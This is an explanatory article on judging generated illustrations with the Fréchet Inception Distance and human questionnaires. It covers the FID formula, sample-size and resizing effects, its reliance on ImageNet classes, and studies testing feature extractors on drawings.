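# Judging Generated Illustrations with the Fréchet Inception Distance and Human Questionnaires

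## What has to be judged in a generated illustration?

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is a number that researchers use to compare a set of computer-generated images with a set of existing ones. A lower number means that the two sets are more alike in their overall statistics. Researchers first applied it to generated photographs, and they now report it for generated illustrations as well: pictures that go with a line of a story or a poem, or that redraw an existing picture in an artist's manner. Such an illustration has a source, and a viewer who knows the source can see whether the picture fits it. For that reason many papers print a second kind of evidence next to FID, the results of a questionnaire in which people look at the pictures and answer structured questions about them. (Papers also call this a user study or a human evaluation.)

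### Illustrating a sentence and redrawing a picture

In one task, a user types a sentence such as "a small dog chases a large cat" and the program returns a picture. The sentence specifies only the two animals, their sizes, and which one chases the other. The program has to choose everything else, including the dog's breed, whether the chase happens in a street or a garden, and whether the picture is in pencil or watercolour.

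Lines from stories are harder because they depend on the lines around them. Roemmele, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Behind the Scenes*, call the task of illustrating such lines narrative scene illustration and take their lines from five-sentence stories about everyday life. In one story, Alice is getting married in a few weeks and forgets to return her mother's call. Her mother leaves an angry message and threatens to miss the wedding. The story ends: "Alice called her mother and apologized profusely." That line doesn't mention a wedding, but a language model given the whole story described a suitable picture in which a wedding dress hangs on a closet door behind the woman with the telephone.

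A poem's meaning can lie even further from its literal words. In *TangPoetryBench*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) discuss a Chinese frontier poem by Wang Changling that mentions the moon over the mountain passes and soldiers on an endless march. They interpret the poem as being about the desolation of war and the longing for home. A picture could show the moon, the passes and the soldiers without conveying that meaning.

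The other task starts from a picture. A publisher might have a photograph of a mountain with a hut at its foot, on the left, and want it in the manner of Korky Paul, a children's book illustrator. This is called style transfer, which *MISS GAN* (Barzilay, Berkovitz Shalev and Giryes, 2021) describes as making an image that resembles a style reference while keeping the content of the source. In examples from *Staying True to the Origin* (2026), a moderate setting changes the palette but keeps the perspective of a street and the silhouettes of animals recognisable. A stronger setting gives an armoured figure ink-like contours and a giraffe a texture like coffee beans.

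Neither task has a single right answer. Hundreds of drawings would suit the dog and the cat. Korky Paul never drew a version of the mountain photograph, so there is no original to check the output against. *GANILLA* (Hicsonmez, Samet and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for children's book illustration built from a collection of photographs and a collection of book pages, with no photograph linked to any page.

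### The programs that make the pictures

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. Training runs the network on examples and changes those values in small steps to reduce its errors.

An image generator consists of one or more neural networks that produce pictures. Older work on illustration mostly uses generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator makes images and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real examples. The generator is trained to make images that the discriminator misclassifies. Most recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. A diffusion model makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, guided by the sentence or the original picture.

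### Four qualities that can fail separately

A viewer can fault a generated illustration on four grounds. Visual quality is how well made or convincing the image looks, whatever it shows. Style is how the image appears to be drawn or painted, including its line, colour, texture and degree of abstraction. Semantic preservation is whether the image shows what its sentence says or, in a redrawn picture, the same things as the original. Composition is how things are arranged in the picture, including their relative size, their grouping and the framing. Both running examples can fail on any of these grounds.

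| Quality | The dog and the cat | The mountain and the hut |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | The dog has five legs | The hut dissolves into smears |
| Style | The user wanted an ink drawing and got something like a photograph | The result looks like the photograph behind a colour filter |
| Semantic preservation | The cat chases the dog | The hut has vanished, or an animal's face floats in the sky |
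| Composition | The edge of the picture cuts off half the chase | The hut has moved to the right and stands as tall as the mountain |

Hicsonmez and colleagues show outputs of CycleGAN, an earlier GAN for translating one kind of image into another, that have the illustrator's style but also animal faces placed at random in the air. In their examples, a rival system called DualGAN mostly has the opposite fault, keeping the scene but failing to apply the style. *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (Deng, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two faults in attempts to imitate famous paintings, where some outputs lose the structure of the scene and others keep it but show almost none of the painter's style.

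An illustration can also look good and still miss the meaning of its text. Hu and colleagues print a polished, attractive landscape for Wang Changling's poem and count it as a failure because it is generic. Conversely, an image may contain every object and relation in its text and still look artificial, as Hartwig, Engel and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Quality Metrics for Text-to-Image Generation*. They recommend reporting scores for visual quality and fidelity to the text separately, even where a paper also gives their average. Lokesh, Singh and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to style transfer in *StyleJudge*, scoring style, content and rendering separately so that a ruined scene is not mistaken for a stylistic success.

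Composition is the quality most likely to be judged as part of another one. Papers on style transfer usually use the broad term "content". Deng and colleagues told their participants that content means the scene the image represents, including the background, regardless of how the artist renders it, and that any new object the style introduces counts against the result. Lokesh and colleagues combined objects, layout and fine structural detail into one content score. With a definition like that, a low score for the redrawn mountain could mean that the hut is missing or that it has moved, and an art director would want to know which.

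The qualities overlap somewhat. Deng and colleagues include Picasso's *Guernica* among their style references partly because it challenges the idea that style and content separate cleanly. Its distorted bodies are a way of drawing and also a large part of what the painting shows. They also doubt that the rectangles of a Mondrian can convey a concrete subject. Illustration has milder versions of the same problem. If an illustrator always draws large heads on small bodies, a faithful imitation has to change the proportions in the photograph. A researcher can decide in advance whether that counts as good style or bad composition and tell the raters, which is better than leaving each of them to guess.

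### Two meanings of "composition"

The British gallery Tate defines composition as the arrangement of elements within a work of art. Its example is a painting of mares and foals by George Stubbs, in which the animals form a roughly conical group that gives the picture stability. Composition is distinct from subject. Duccio, Guercino and Rembrandt all painted the raising of Lazarus with essentially the same figures, but their compositions have little in common.

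In machine-learning papers, "compositional" refers instead to the way a text combines objects, attributes and relations into one meaning. Hartwig and colleagues use "compositional quality" for how well an image matches that combination. Their example prompt describes an astronaut floating in the ocean and holding a piña colada with an orange-coloured decoration. A generator has to produce the astronaut, the ocean and the drink, put the drink in the astronaut's hand, and apply the colour to the decoration rather than the spacesuit, which is called attribute binding. "A large dog chases a small cat" and "A small dog chases a large cat" contain the same words, so a program that checked only for the presence of the words could not tell them apart.

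Compositional quality in this sense belongs to semantic preservation. The word "composition" on its own is best kept for the arrangement of the picture.

Meaning and composition overlap where a text mentions position or size. If a sentence puts the dog to the left of the cat, a picture with the dog on the right gets the meaning wrong because of its placement. If the sentence describes a small dog and a large cat, the dog can still take up more of the page when it is close to the viewer and the cat is in the distance. The sentence specifies the size of the animals but leaves open how much of the page each one fills, which is a matter of composition. A photograph leaves much less open, since it already has an arrangement that the redrawn version can keep or lose.

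### Scoring one image and scoring a set

Suppose a generator has illustrated a thousand sentences. A researcher can compare each picture with its own sentence and score how well they fit. This image-level score depends on the picture's pairing, which is its link to the one sentence or original it came from. The researcher may then average the thousand scores to get a single figure for the generator, but each score still depends on the pairing.

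For a set-level score, by contrast, the researcher ignores the sentences and compares the thousand pictures as a group with a reference set, a collection of existing images chosen as the standard. For the mountain photograph and others like it, the natural reference set would be published drawings by Korky Paul. This choice matters because the behaviour of FID necessarily depends on the structure of the reference set, as Lee and Pak (2026) stress in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*.

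FID compares two sets of images rather than scoring each image separately. It first passes every image through a feature extractor, a trained neural network that turns the image into a list of numbers describing what it looks like. Comparing pixels directly would be of little use, because two good drawings of the same dog may not match in a single pixel. Standard FID uses Inception-v3, which gives 2,048 numbers per image and was trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs labelled with the objects in them. FID is the distance between the statistics of those numbers in the two sets.

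The FID calculation uses neither the sentences nor the photographs that the generator was meant to redraw. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek, 2026), a survey of ways to measure whether meaning survives transmission, concludes that FID describes a whole collection and does not show whether a particular image has kept the content of its source. Of the four qualities, a set-level score is therefore least suited to measuring the two that concern an illustration's relation to its own source.

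### Why papers report FID, and why they also ask people

Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced FID in 2017, in a paper on training GANs. The best-known earlier score, the Inception Score, used only the generated images, while FID compared them with real ones. FID also suited the way people were building generators because it doesn't require a correct picture for each input, which is missing when a program redraws a photograph in an illustrator's style. It needs no human raters either, and anyone with the same images, feature extractor and reference set can repeat the calculation. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) defends automatic measures on similar grounds, as a reproducible baseline where large human studies are impractical, but notes that researchers have repeatedly questioned FID as a stand-in for visual quality. Habit presumably also played a part, because once earlier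 papers had reported FID, new ones had to report it too if readers were to compare them.

Questionnaires let people compare a picture with its source, and let researchers ask about one quality at a time. Deng and colleagues call user studies the de facto standard for style transfer, despite their cost and poor reproducibility, and Lokesh and colleagues treat human evaluation as the reference that automatic scores should match. Researchers who want to replace FID with a better automatic measure still tend to rely on human evaluation. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), for example, proposes a score that draws on several feature extractors, but cautions that this score does not replace human evaluation.

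But a questionnaire measures only the qualities its questions cover. Hicsonmez and colleagues showed people sample drawings by an illustrator and asked whether the same artist had drawn another image, a question about style. They also asked people to rank four versions by visual appeal and to pick the type of scene from a list that included beach, forest and valley. None of these questions concerns arrangement, so if the hut had moved to the other side of the mountain, a participant could have answered them all without noticing.

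## How is FID calculated, and what does a score mean?

FID compares the average and spread of the Inception-v3 numbers in the generated set with those in the reference set. The two sets can be different sizes.

### From images to a mean and a covariance

Inception-v3 normally works on images of 299 by 299 pixels, so the software first resizes every image to that size. The network then processes the image in layers, each of which computes new numbers from the output of the previous one. The last pooling layer produces 2,048 numbers, which the final layer uses to predict what a photograph shows, for example a breed of dog. FID uses those 2,048 numbers rather than the prediction, as in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel et al., 2017).

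Each of these numbers, called a feature, measures how strongly the image matches some pattern that the network learned from photographs. The network averages the match over every position in the image, which removes most of the information about where the pattern occurred. Most features have no simple name. Patterns learned from photographs may not suit drawings.

The software next averages each feature over all the images in a set, which gives a list of 2,048 averages called the mean. It also computes the covariance, a table (matrix) with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns. The diagonal holds the variance of each feature, which is the average squared distance from that feature's mean. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation. Each of the other entries describes how two features vary together. It is positive if images with a high value for one feature tend to have a high value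 for the other, and negative if they tend to have a low one. The rest of the calculation uses only the mean and covariance of each set.

### The formula

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½)

Here m₁ and S₁ are the mean and covariance of the reference set, and m₂ and S₂ are those of the generated set. The term ‖m₁ − m₂‖² is the sum of the 2,048 squared differences between the averages in m₁ and those in m₂. Tr is the trace, the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The term (S₁S₂)^½ is a matrix square root, a matrix that gives S₁S₂ when multiplied by itself. A matrix can have several square roots, just as 9 has both 3 and −3. The usual software takes the positive option throughout, as Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020) explain in *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*.

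The formula is easier to follow if the network returns just one number per image. Each covariance is then a single variance, and the trace part becomes s₁² + s₂² − 2s₁s₂ = (s₁ − s₂)², where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. FID is then the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations.

Suppose that, for one feature, the reference set has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and the generated set has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The means differ by 0.10, which contributes 0.01 when squared. The standard deviations also differ by 0.10, which contributes another 0.01, so the FID is 0.02. If all 2,048 features differed by this much and varied independently, the contributions would add up to about 41.

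The formula needs the whole covariance matrix because real features do not vary independently. For example, one feature might respond to fur and another to grass, each with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10 in both sets. Comparing the features one at a time then gives a distance of zero. But the furry animals are mostly on grass in the reference set (a correlation of 0.6) and mostly off it in the generated set (a correlation of −0.6). Each covariance matrix has a trace of 0.02, the trace of the matrix square root is 0.016, and the FID is 0.02 + 0.02 − 2 × 0.016 = 0.008.

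FID is named after the Fréchet distance, also known as the Wasserstein-2 distance, between two probability distributions. If the distributions are pictured as two heaps of sand, the formula gives the smallest average squared distance that the grains must travel to turn one heap into the other, provided that both heaps are Gaussian, which means bell-shaped in every direction. Heusel and colleagues reasoned that two distributions are identical only if the averages of many functions agree, including the squares, cubes and higher powers of the features. For practical reasons they stopped at the mean and the covariance, and they chose the Gaussian because it assumes the least beyond those two quantities. Borji (2021), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, notes that real features might not follow a Gaussian.

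FID is zero when the means and covariances match exactly, and it has no upper limit. Swapping the two sets doesn't change it. In the one-feature example, a generated set with too little variety and one with too much could both score 0.02, so the score alone doesn't show which it is. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, produced the same ambiguity with all 2,048 features of real images. Pulling the features a fifth of the way towards their mean gave nearly the same score as pushing them a tenth further out.

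### The original test on damaged photographs

Heusel and colleagues tested their new score by damaging photographs on purpose. They used CelebA, a large collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. They computed the reference mean and covariance from the whole collection, and compared these with 50,000 randomly selected photographs at rising levels of damage. In five of the tests they

- mixed in random noise, up to 75% of the image,
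- blurred the photographs,
- covered parts of each face with five black rectangles,
- twisted the image into a swirl, or
- turned up to 30% of the pixels black or white.

In a sixth test they left the photographs intact but replaced up to 75% of the faces with pictures from ImageNet.

FID rose with every increase in damage in all six tests, while the older Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or even improved. This was a good argument for preferring FID in 2017, and the tests still show that FID responds to gross damage.

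These tests show less about how to read a particular score. Each test compared different amounts of one kind of damage, so a blurred set and a swirled set with equal scores may not look equally bad to a person. The ImageNet test, unlike the others, replaced faces with good photographs of other subjects, and FID rose because fewer of the pictures showed faces. A high score can therefore come from badly made pictures or from well-made pictures of the wrong subjects. If an illustrator's published drawings include few mountains, a set of excellent mountain drawings in that illustrator's style could score poorly.

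### How the number of images changes the score

Small sets get worse scores than large ones, even when every image is real, because chance differences between samples raise the score. If two samples of 100 images come from the same source and one feature has a standard deviation of 0.20, the expected squared difference between their means is 0.04/100 + 0.04/100 = 0.0008. Squared differences cannot cancel out, so over 2,048 such features they add about 1.6 to the score. The covariance adds much more, since over two million distinct entries are estimated from the same 100 images.

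A small set of images also limits the rank of the covariance matrix S, which is the number of independent directions in which the image features vary. For N images, the rank is at most N − 1. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj write S = CCᵀ, where Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns exchanged. Each column of C holds one image's features minus the mean, divided by √(N − 1). Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the last column can be calculated from the others, and at most N − 1 columns are independent. Similarly, in ordinary space, two points lie on a line and three points lie in a plane.

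Three hundred drawings can vary in at most 299 of the 2,048 directions, and a set needs at least 2,049 images to vary in all of them. In the other 1,749 directions the drawings have no variance, so all of the reference set's variance there is added to the score. If the reference set had a standard deviation of 0.20 in every direction, those directions would add 1,749 × 0.04, or about 70, even if the 300 drawings were a random selection from the reference set. Real features vary more in some directions than in others, so the actual penalty depends on the reference set. If the reference set is a single illustrator's published work, it may also contain only a few hundred drawings, and then both sets lack variance in some directions, but not the same ones.

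Some researchers avoid standard FID when they have few images. *Evaluation of Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks for data augmentation* (2020) describes a project on chest X-rays with fewer than 2,048 training images. According to the paper, the matrix square root can produce complex numbers and undefined values with so few images, so the project used an earlier layer of Inception-v3 with 768 features. The resulting score of 1.289 is not comparable with a standard FID. But the problem is numerical, and a small set still has an FID, although an inflated one. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj found a way to compute the trace from as few as 128 generated images without building the large matrix root, and their result matches the usual one up to rounding errors.

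The size of the inflation is easiest to see when both sets of images are real photographs. Chen compared separate groups of pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) compared random subsets of ImageNet with its full training set of 1.2 million photographs. A perfect measure would be close to zero in every row of this table.

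| Real photographs compared | Number of images | FID | FID × number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two groups (Chen) | 200 each | 121.0 | 24,200 |
| CIFAR-10, two groups (Chen) | 512 each | 76.0 | 38,900 |
| CIFAR-10, two groups (Chen) | 2,000 each | 24.3 | 48,600 |
| CIFAR-10, two groups (Chen) | 25,000 each | 1.99 | 49,800 |
| ImageNet subset and full set (Vashist and colleagues) | 10,000 | 4.13 | 41,300 |
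| ImageNet subset and full set (Vashist and colleagues) | 30,000 | 1.37 | 41,100 |
| ImageNet subset and full set (Vashist and colleagues) | 50,000 | 0.85 | 42,500 |

The last column is nearly constant within each collection once the sets are large. Chong and Forsyth (2019) derived this pattern mathematically in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showing that a score from N generated images equals, on average, the true distance plus roughly K/N, where K is a constant. For the ImageNet subsets the true distance is practically zero, so almost the whole score is K/N.

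With sets of 200 images, the effect can outweigh everything else that influences the score. Chen also used 200 images to test a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, and its best setting scored 130.8. Real photographs scored 121.0 under the same conditions, so 130.8 is a much better result than it appears on its own.

Chong and Forsyth showed that using the same number of images for every generator isn't enough to make FID scores comparable, because K differs from one generator to another. When they plotted the scores of two separately trained GANs of identical design against 1/N, the lines crossed, so which GAN scored better depended on the number of images. They instead compute FID at 15 values of N, fit a straight line to the scores against 1/N, and extend it to 1/N = 0. This works for sets of many thousands of images, but it is much less reliable for a few hundred drawings, because the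 1/N pattern breaks down there. Based on Chen's score at 2,000 images, the 1/N pattern would predict a score of about 243 at 200 images, twice what Chen measured.

Heusel and colleagues generated 50,000 images for each score and recommended at least 10,000. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which some researchers prefer for smaller sets. KID compares Inception features pair by pair, and its estimate is correct on average for any number of images.

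### How the reference set and the image files change the score

The same generated images get a different score if the researcher changes the reference set. In the one-feature example, the generated set had a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10 and scored 0.02. It would have scored zero against a reference set with the same mean and standard deviation. A researcher who wants to test imitations of Korky Paul could compare them with the drawings from one of his books, from all of them, or from children's books in general. Each choice gives its own FID, so readers can't check a published score unless the paper states which reference set it used.

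For the same reason, a score such as 20 isn't good or bad in itself. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, report scores for versions of StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, each measured against the collection it was trained on. The score was 2.98 for photographs of human faces, 20.16 for dogs, and 65.32 for MetFaces, a much smaller collection of faces from works of art. These differences reflect the collections and their sizes as well as the quality of the generated pictures.

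Resizing, the first step of the calculation, can change the score. When software shrinks a picture from 1,024 to 299 pixels across, each new pixel replaces several old ones. Well-designed software averages over an area of the original picture that gets larger the more the picture is shrunk. If that area is too small, fine detail turns into jagged edges and false patterns, known as aliasing.

Parmar and colleagues resized one set of real face photographs by several methods and computed FID between the results. The scores should have been close to zero because the photographs were the same. Two careful methods were 0.64 apart. Measured against one of these, the methods in two common FID programs, based on the software libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch, scored 4.34 and 4.36. The crudest method, which keeps only one pixel out of every few, scored 7.43. By comparison, the scores of competing face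 generators typically differed by less than 1.

Resizing both sets of images with the same poor method removes the mismatch, but the method still affects the score. Using the PyTorch method for both sets improved StyleGAN2's score for faces from 2.98 to 2.75, although its images were the same. Parmar and colleagues take this as a sign that careful resizing makes FID more sensitive to real differences. They also found cases where the resizing method changed which generator, or which stage of a generator's training, had the best score.

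File compression also affects FID. The JPEG format saves space by discarding detail that people hardly notice. Parmar and colleagues saved 256-pixel face photographs as JPEGs at quality 75, the default in a popular image library. The FID between the JPEGs and the uncompressed versions was about 21, even though the two looked practically identical.

Compression can also improve a score. One generator was trained on JPEG photographs of churches but had not fully learned to reproduce their compression artifacts. Compressing its output lowered the FID from 4.00 to 3.48, even though the churches were no better drawn and the images lost some detail.

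Both effects can distort a comparison between scanned book pages and generated images, because the scans are often JPEGs of one size and the generated images uncompressed files of another. Pen drawings may be affected more than photographs, since careless resizing damages details such as thin dark lines. Parmar and colleagues released a program, clean-fid, that standardizes the resizing method. Its scores are comparable only if everyone in the comparison uses it and stores the images in the same way.

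### Why a low score does not prove that two sets are alike

Vashist and colleagues conclude from their ImageNet subsets that a low FID is not sufficient evidence that a generator has learned the full range of the reference set. Subsets of 10,000 photographs, less than 1% of the training set, scored between 0.85 and 4.13, which would normally count as very strong for a generator. A program that merely stored those photographs and reproduced them would score just as well.

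The warning about copying is sound, but the subsets were chosen at random, so they were fair samples of the whole and arguably should have a low distance. Showing that FID can miss a real difference would require two clearly different sets that still have a low distance.

It is easy to construct two different sets of features with an FID of zero. Suppose that one feature follows a bell curve in the reference set, with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10. In the generated set, half of the images have a value of exactly 0.30 and the other half exactly 0.50. The mean is again 0.40 and the standard deviation 0.10, so the FID is zero, even though no generated image has a value near 0.40, the most common value in the reference set. Vashist and colleagues give a two-dimensional example, in which two different pentagons of points have the same mean and covariance and hence a distance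 of zero. Chen proves that for any set of features with some spread, there is a different set with the same mean and covariance.

Chen also showed that this can happen with actual images. The experiment began with 512 images of random noise, each 64 by 64 pixels, and a reference set of ImageNet photographs. An optimisation program repeatedly adjusted the pixels to bring the mean and covariance of the images' Inception features closer to those of the reference set, while Inception-v3 stayed fixed. The final images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while 512 real ImageNet photographs kept out of the reference set scored 58.6. By FID, the noise was closer to the reference set than the real photographs were. When Chen repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, the noise scored 31.1 and the real photographs 76.0.

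Part of that gap comes from the small number of images. Using only 512 images raised the FID of the real photographs, as small sets usually do. It raised the noise's FID much less, because the program had fitted the noise to the same reference set that Chen then used for scoring, including that set's chance peculiarities.

Larger sets do not solve the problem. Working with lists of features instead of images, Chen built artificial features that fell into two clusters but had the same underlying mean and covariance as real ones, without fitting them to the chance peculiarities of a particular sample. With 2,000 items in each set, the artificial features scored 24.5 and real ones 24.3. With 25,000, the scores were 2.00 and 1.99. The artificial features no longer scored better than the real ones, but the scores were still too close to distinguish them.

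KID also failed to detect the noise images. Chen's own test, based on how similar the images within each set are to one another, clearly separated them from the photographs using the same Inception features. The 2,048 numbers per image therefore still contained the difference between noise and photographs, and FID lost it by reducing each set to a mean and a covariance.

An ordinary generator is unlikely to produce such noise by accident. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj also optimised for FID directly, but while training generators, and got more encouraging results. Adding FID to the training goal of one GAN cut its score on CIFAR-10 from about 22 to about 11. When they tuned another, already trained GAN for a lower FID, some of its pictures visibly improved, including one in which a dog's missing head appeared. Their generators had already learned to make pictures of animals and could change only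 within the limits of that training, whereas Chen's program could set each pixel to any value.

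## Does FID work on drawings as well as on photographs?

Inception-v3 learned its features by sorting ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, a task that didn't reward it for keeping information irrelevant to the sorting. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) argues that the network's 2,048 features correspond almost directly to ImageNet classes, because its final layer predicts the class directly from them.

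### Outlines, flat colour and missing texture

Sawada and Katsurai (2024), in *Evaluation of Illustration Generators with Domain-Specific Representations*, note that illustrations tend to have smooth surfaces and much less fine texture than photographs. A photograph of a cat contains thousands of hairs, while a drawing of the same cat may be a black outline filled with flat orange. Many illustrations are also abstract. Barzilay and colleagues describe the children's book pages in their collection as highly abstract, and think this is why their program lost small shapes and details when it redrew photographs. Some illustrations do have plenty of texture, such as those with dense hatching or on watercolour paper, but it differs from the texture of fur or grass.

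The lack of texture matters because networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on it. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) had people and four such networks sort the same pictures into 16 object categories. Both the people and the networks did well on ordinary photographs, whether in colour or greyscale. The networks did much worse than the people on black silhouettes, and the gap was wider on edge drawings.

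Some of that gap could exist because the networks had never seen a sketch. The researchers therefore made 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, did so 22.1% of the time, and GoogLeNet, a forerunner of Inception-v3, did so 31.2% of the time.

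This preference isn't built into the networks. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings and trained a new ResNet-50 on the results. It classified images by shape 81% of the time. The ordinary ResNet-50 had the right class among its top five predictions for only 16.4% of the repainted pictures, against 92.9% of normal photographs.

None of this proves that FID fails on drawings, because FID doesn't require the network to identify what they show. If Inception-v3 classifies an illustrator's cats as envelopes, it may do the same with good imitations of them, and the two sets will still get similar features. FID becomes misleading if the features barely change when a drawing gets visibly worse, or change a lot for reasons no viewer would care about.

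### How closely FID follows ImageNet classes

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found the second kind of trouble even in photographs. They computed which parts of a generated picture had the most influence on FID. In pictures of human faces, these parts were mostly outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people in general, so the network responded to things that do have a class, such as seat belts, bow ties and mortarboards. In pictures of cats, which have several ImageNet classes, the most influential parts were mostly on the cat. The result for faces is more worrying for illustration, because children's books are full of people.

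The researchers then lowered FID without changing the generator or any of the pictures. They generated 250,000 faces with StyleGAN2 and gave each one a weight, which a program adjusted to minimize the weighted set's FID. Drawing 50,000 faces according to these weights cut the score from 5.30 to 1.78. The pictures with high weights contained about as many flawed faces as those with low weights, although a reduction of that size ought to be obvious to the eye.

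As a check, they repeated the comparison with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. The distance fell by only 4.3%. Most of the improvement in FID came from matching the mix of ImageNet classes that Inception-v3 detected in the real photographs.

This can also happen by accident. Projected FastGAN, a GAN that used a network trained on ImageNet inside its discriminator, reached about the same FID as StyleGAN2 on faces, although its faces were visibly more distorted. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still considered FID dependable for tracking a single training run, and thought large values were a fairly reliable sign of failure. They warned about using it to compare generators that differ in design or training.

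These experiments date from 2022 and used GANs that newer generators have since overtaken. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) compared images from a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, with COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. They split the FID of 14.6 into contributions from separate directions in feature space. ImageNet classes were still visible in a direction best described by foods such as crab, mashed potato and burritos, but it contributed only 2.5%. The generated pictures were simpler than the photographs, and the largest contribution, 24.0%, came from a direction that runs from cluttered scenes to pictures of a single subject.

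If the same holds for drawings, a generator that illustrated "a small dog chases a large cat" with two animals on a plain background might get a worse FID, even if the picture suited the sentence perfectly, because the book pages that Barzilay and colleagues collected as a reference set mostly show complex scenes. Another extractor wouldn't necessarily help. Lee and Kim found a similar leading direction with DINOv2, a newer network trained without class labels.

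### Eight feature extractors and a set of damaged drawings

Sawada and Katsurai tested FID on drawings and compared Inception-v3 with seven other feature extractors. Two of the eight were trained on ImageNet photographs with class labels. Three were trained on the same photographs without labels, by methods that teach a network to give similar features to altered copies of one image. The last three were trained without labels on Danbooru2020, a large collection of illustrations, mostly in the style of Japanese anime and manga.

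In their first experiment, they cropped 30,000 characters' faces from Danbooru2020 and damaged them at three levels in five of the ways that Heusel and colleagues had used on celebrity photographs: black rectangles, blur, random noise, black and white pixels, and swirl. FID rose with the level of damage for every extractor, including Inception-v3, so at this basic level it works on drawings.

Scores from the extractors trained on illustrations rose more slowly with blur and more quickly with noise. Sawada and Katsurai attribute this to the smoothness of drawings, since a little blur removes hardly anything from a flat area, while specks of noise stand out on it. They rescaled every extractor's scores to a common range, so the curves show how each score rose from level to level, but not which extractor was more sensitive overall.

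Swirl gave nearly the same curve with every extractor, even though it bends the shapes in a drawing and leaves the texture mostly intact. An extractor that represents drawn shapes better might have been expected to produce a different curve.

The experiment also showed that tests designed for photographs don't always suit drawings. Besides FID, the researchers computed precision, the share of generated images whose features fall within the region occupied by the real ones. With several extractors, precision improved at the highest level of damage. For damage by black rectangles and by black and white pixels, this effect was strongest with the extractors trained on illustrations. Drawings often contain areas of pure black or white, so these networks apparently treated the damage as normal. Sawada and Katsurai concluded that these two kinds of damage are unsuitable for testing measures for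 illustrations.

### Ranking a generator of drawn hands

Damage tests don't show which extractor is closest to human judgement, so the second experiment used human judges. The researchers trained a GAN on 58,536 drawings of hands cropped from illustrations. They chose hands because drawing style affects hands less than faces, and because a wrong number of fingers is easy to see. They saved a copy of the generator, called a checkpoint, every 10 epochs (passes through the training images) up to epoch 200, then generated 50,000 images from each of the 20 checkpoints.

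Thirty participants aged 19 to 24 saw two hands at a time, made by different checkpoints from the same random starting point, and chose the one with better visual quality. They made 59,490 choices, an average of 1,983 each in about an hour, or roughly two seconds per pair. The researchers used these choices to rank the checkpoints and compared this ranking with those by FID and other measures. The table gives the rank correlations. Recall, the reverse of precision, is the share of real images whose features fall within the region occupied by the generated ones.

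| Feature extractor | Training images | Class labels | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Yes | 0.765 | −0.275 | 0.844 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Yes | 0.798 | 0.023 | 0.872 |
| MoCo v2 | ImageNet | No | 0.654 | −0.024 | 0.881 |
| DeepCluster v2 | ImageNet | No | 0.728 | −0.417 | 0.896 |
| SwAV | ImageNet | No | 0.731 | −0.471 | 0.905 |
| SimCLR | Illustrations | No | 0.720 | −0.322 | 0.950 |
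| MoCo v2 | Illustrations | No | 0.916 | 0.314 | 0.893 |
| SwAV | Illustrations | No | 0.492 | −0.137 | 0.949 |

Standard FID agreed fairly well with the participants, at 0.765. The best extractor trained on illustrations raised the agreement to 0.916, and the worst lowered it to 0.492. Sawada and Katsurai conclude that extractors trained on illustrations are best for evaluating illustration generators.

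That conclusion is stronger than the table supports. In the two direct comparisons it allows, training on illustrations instead of photographs raised the correlation from 0.654 to 0.916 with MoCo v2 but lowered it from 0.731 to 0.492 with SwAV. The average correlation is 0.71 for the three extractors trained on illustrations and 0.70 for the three trained on photographs without labels. Sawada and Katsurai attribute SwAV's poor result to the illustration collection, which consists mostly of female characters. SwAV learns by sorting images into groups, and such similar images form few distinct groups. They also trained the illustration extractors for 100 epochs instead of the usual 800, so longer training might improve all three.

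Twenty checkpoints is also a small number to rank. By a standard approximation, the 95% range is about 0.49 to 0.90 for the value of 0.765, and about 0.80 to 0.97 for 0.916. Inception-v3 also received images resized by its traditional, cruder method, while the other seven extractors received carefully resized ones.

Recall measures variety, which nobody can judge from two hands at a time, yet in the recall column seven of the eight extractors agreed with the participants better than they did with FID. This is probably because both the quality and the variety of the hands improved during training, so any measure that rises with training time would agree with the participants. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also considered FID dependable specifically for following a single training run. The figure of 0.765 may therefore be too optimistic for the more common case of comparing a paper's own generator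 with those of other groups.

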